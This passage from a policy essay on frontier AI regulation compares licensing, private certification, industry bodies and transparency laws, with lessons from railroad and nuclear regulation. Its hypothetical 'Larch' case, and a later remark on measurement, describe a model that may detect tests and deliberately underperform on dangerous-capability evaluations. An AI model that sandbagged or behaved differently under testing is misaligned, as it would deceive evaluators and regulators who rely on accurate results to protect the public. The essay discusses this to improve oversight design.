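So a single rule for all AI products would be a mistake, and there is a good case for applying the stricter rule only to the most capable models. But nobody can estimate p very well for those models, and the developer will supply much of the evidence. A company that wants to release its model has an incentive to argue that p is tiny and D is huge.

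### Who can stop a release, and who investigates afterward?

A safety regulator that had to go to court to enforce its orders would have the same trouble the early Interstate Commerce Commission had with railroad rates. All three proposals in Congress would give the government more power than that. Hashim criticizes Anthropic's draft bill as much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, partly because the government would have to persuade a judge before blocking a model.

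An official who can delay a valuable product will face pressure from the company and perhaps from the president. In November 2026, PBS News reported that staff at the federal testing center were informally answering to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. This is political influence rather than capture by a company, but a company with allies in the White House could try to influence the staff through them.

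The official should therefore have to explain each decision in writing, whether it blocks a model or lets it through. The July version of the FRONTIER Act required a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk" before the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model, though a provisional order could come sooner. This requirement protects developers from arbitrary orders but does little to protect the public from an official who quietly approves a dangerous model, since most people who might be harmed would not know there was anything to challenge.

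If something goes wrong, someone who did not write the rules or approve the model should investigate, as the National Transportation Safety Board did after the San Bruno explosion. A similar board for AI would compete with the regulator for experts. It would also need reports of smaller failures before they led to a disaster. The SAFE AI Act would require companies to report incidents, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Companies will argue over what counts as an incident, so the definition deserves as much attention as the penalties.

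### Licensing and its alternatives

Licensing is the oldest of the main proposals for frontier AI. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, proposed safety standards, a system for registering and reporting on advanced models, and ways to make companies comply. These might include licenses to release or even develop a model. The standards would include risk assessments before release, outside scrutiny, and monitoring afterward. Some of Anderljung's coauthors worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI openly favored licensing the most powerful models at the time.

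A safety license should depend only on whether a particular model is safe enough, and the law could forbid the regulator to consider whether the market has room for it. This would help answer the usual objection to licensing, that established companies would use it to keep out competitors. The history of trucking is a good reason to worry about that, but trucking was under economic regulation, in which commissions often asked whether the public needed another company. The requirements for AI could also increase with the danger. In the July version of the FRONTIER Act, each higher tier of developers had to meet the requirements of the tiers below plus some of its own. Tiers like these can spare small developers the most expensive tests, though companies with big legal departments would still have an advantage.

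Informal approval may be worse than a license. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach to new models. If companies already need the government's informal approval, a published procedure would at least give a small developer grounds to object when officials treat it worse than a large one.

Dean Ball, a policy researcher who later worked in the Trump White House, proposed a different system in his 2025 paper *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. The government would authorize and oversee private bodies, which would certify developers that volunteered. In return, certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over what customers did with their models. Private bodies could pay higher salaries than the government and change their tests more quickly.

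The main danger is that developers would go to whichever body required the least of them. The government could withdraw a lax body's authority, but it would need experts to notice the laxity, and the system was supposed to save it from hiring many of them. Protection from lawsuits would also weaken a kind of pressure that doesn't depend on an alert regulator, which the 1908 liability law put on railroads. But the protection in Ball's plan covers only misuse by customers.

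The SAFE AI Act, by contrast, adds liability. The Institute for Security and Technology also thinks a developer's other duties would lack consequences without liability for severe harm, but it points out that the blueprint it reviewed had not turned this principle into a workable standard. It may be very difficult to prove which model caused a disaster, or to collect damages larger than the company is worth.

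A third possibility is an industry body under government supervision. American stockbrokers have one, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. Its members' fees help fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it and must approve most of its rules. The nuclear industry founded a looser version, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Its inspectors include engineers from other companies' plants, who know what to look for. They also have a reason to be strict, because one company's accident can turn the public against the whole industry.

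The political scientist Joseph Rees gave the nuclear institute a good deal of credit in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), but thought it also depended on the threat of action by the NRC. The institute keeps its plant ratings confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell when it has been too lenient. It had also existed for more than twenty years when workers found the hole at Davis-Besse. AI companies might use shared standards to slow down a newcomer, or agree that a difficult test was unnecessary. They also compete with each other much harder than the owners of neighboring power plants did.

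Transparency rules require the least of companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that lawmakers in California, New York and Michigan, after a fight over a stricter California bill, turned to bills that would make large developers publish safety and security protocols. These protocols explain how a company assesses and reduces risks and protects its models. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

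Relying on publicity creates almost no barrier to competitors and leaves no licensing official to capture. The early Massachusetts railroad board also relied on publicity, but it could demand information. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California's law has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their promises. The state must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions. Even Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed the law, said it "does a little, not enough."

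A transparency law is still worth having alongside any of the other systems, because it gives evaluators written promises to check a company against. On its own, it lets a company promise little, and readers of the protocol can't tell whether the engineers follow it. The evidence so far suggests that the greater danger in AI is that companies will weaken the rules that bind them. Government testing and the power to block a model address that danger more directly. If new entrants begin to struggle with the rules, the judgment about which danger is greater should change.

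### One model, two systems

A hypothetical company called Larch is about to release a model that writes software. A Larch engineer notices that the model is bad at breaking into computers in the official tests but much better at it in ordinary work. The tests may be poor, or the model may detect them and perform below its ability.

Under a weak system, Larch writes its own safety plan, in which it commits to running the official tests but not to checking them. It asks three auditing firms for offers and picks one that needs only three weeks. The auditor gets the finished model but not the training records, and can talk only to people Larch approved, who don't include the engineer. The auditor repeats the official tests and gets the same low scores.

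One of the auditor's staff thinks the tests look too easy to recognize and writes a paragraph about it. A manager who hopes to work for Larch again next year moves the paragraph to an appendix, and Larch removes the appendix, calling it confidential. The report goes to an agency that has 60 days to comment and many other reports to read. On day 61, Larch releases the model. A month later, a criminal gang uses it to shut down a hospital's computers, and Larch conducts the investigation.

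Larch gains influence through the safety plan, the choice of auditor, the list of approved employees, the appendix and the deadline, though nobody in this story takes a bribe or lies. If Larch had also lobbied to keep the agency's budget low, that might have mattered more than all the rest.

Under a stronger system, a public standard requires the developer to look for signs that a model behaves differently during tests. The agency assigns the evaluators and pays them from a common fund. They can read the training records and speak to anyone at Larch, and the engineer tells them about the problem on the second day. They ask for logs of the model's ordinary work. Larch takes five weeks to produce them, but the time limit on the evaluation is paused while the evaluators wait, so Larch gains nothing from the delay.

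The evaluators still disagree. Two think the model is hiding an ability, and one thinks the tests are bad. All three findings go on file. The responsible official blocks the release for two months, gives written reasons and orders better tests. Larch challenges the decision in court and gets a quick hearing.

Larch could still influence this system. Its researchers probably helped write the standard, since hardly anyone else understands the problem, and some of the evaluators used to work at Larch. Its chief executive might call the White House to complain that a Chinese competitor is about to release a similar model, and the official might worry about being fired. The company could also argue that the extra tests are a new requirement and apply only to its next model. But if the official gave in, the written findings would let a court, a legislator or a later investigator see what the official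 knew at the time.

The pessimists may also be wrong, and the tests may just have been bad. Larch would then lose two months of sales for nothing, and hospitals that would have used the model to fix their own security would have to wait. A fair evaluation of the stronger system has to count those losses, which are much harder to see than a hospital without computers.

### Is AI too different for these lessons to apply?

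A railroad coupler that worked in 1893 would still have worked in 1903, so the Interstate Commerce Commission had time to learn. An AI regulator's best test may be useless after a year, which is why Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act's 18-month wait its biggest problem. Rapid change also makes it harder for a regulator to keep its expertise current, and in McCarty's model, an agency in that position relies more on the industry's advice. The Interstate Commerce Commission took more than thirty years to become dependent on the railroads' support, and an AI regulator may become dependent on its industry sooner.

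The lack of agreed measurements weakens the comparison more. Regulators could count injured brakemen, and AT&T's limits on signal strength were in decibels. In Gujarat, someone could check a reading by putting a second instrument in the same chimney. There is no equivalent unit for how likely a model is to deceive its developers, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Letting an AI company choose its evaluator would be even worse than letting a factory choose its auditor, because a lenient judgment would be harder to expose.

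Secrecy weakens several of the usual protections against capture, because reporters, courts and consumer groups can't challenge evidence they aren't allowed to see. Nuclear power had this problem when the Atomic Energy Commission kept quiet about its cooling tests. The problem may be worse for AI, because the same ability can be both a commercial secret and a weapon. Giving more people security clearances, especially legislators and inspectors outside the agency, could help, but it increases the risk of leaks, and people with clearances can come to see the world as the agency does.

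AI regulators and companies also hire from one small group of experts, a problem Japan's nuclear regulator had too. Many AI experts are friends or former colleagues. But a strict ban on hiring from companies would leave the government with people who don't understand the models. It makes more sense to hire company experts but keep them out of decisions about their former employers and companies they hope to join. With only about five frontier developers, even this rule might leave too few people to handle some cases.

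The evidence about prices and market entry applies least well to frontier AI, because the companies compete with each other and none of the three proposals would set their prices. Stigler's theory is useful here mainly as a warning about licensing criteria.

Lessons that depend on people's incentives should still apply despite these differences. An evaluator who needs the company's approval for the next contract has a reason to be lenient, whether inspecting a dye factory or testing a language model. A regulator that can't demand information will learn mostly what the company wants to tell it. An official who has to prove that a disaster is imminent before stopping a company will usually let it go ahead. Separating the promotion of an industry from its safety regulation also makes as much sense for AI as it did for nuclear power, provided the safety agency gets enough experts.

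Learning from disasters is much less reliable. California tested its old gas pipes after San Bruno, Japan rewrote its nuclear rules after Fukushima, and American mines had fewer accidents in the period after a miner's death. Those improvements came too late for the people who died, but most people survived to benefit from them. If the worst fears about AI are right, the first serious accident could be too large for anyone to correct the rules afterward. Small failures and near misses would then be the only safe evidence to learn from, and companies currently see most of them first.
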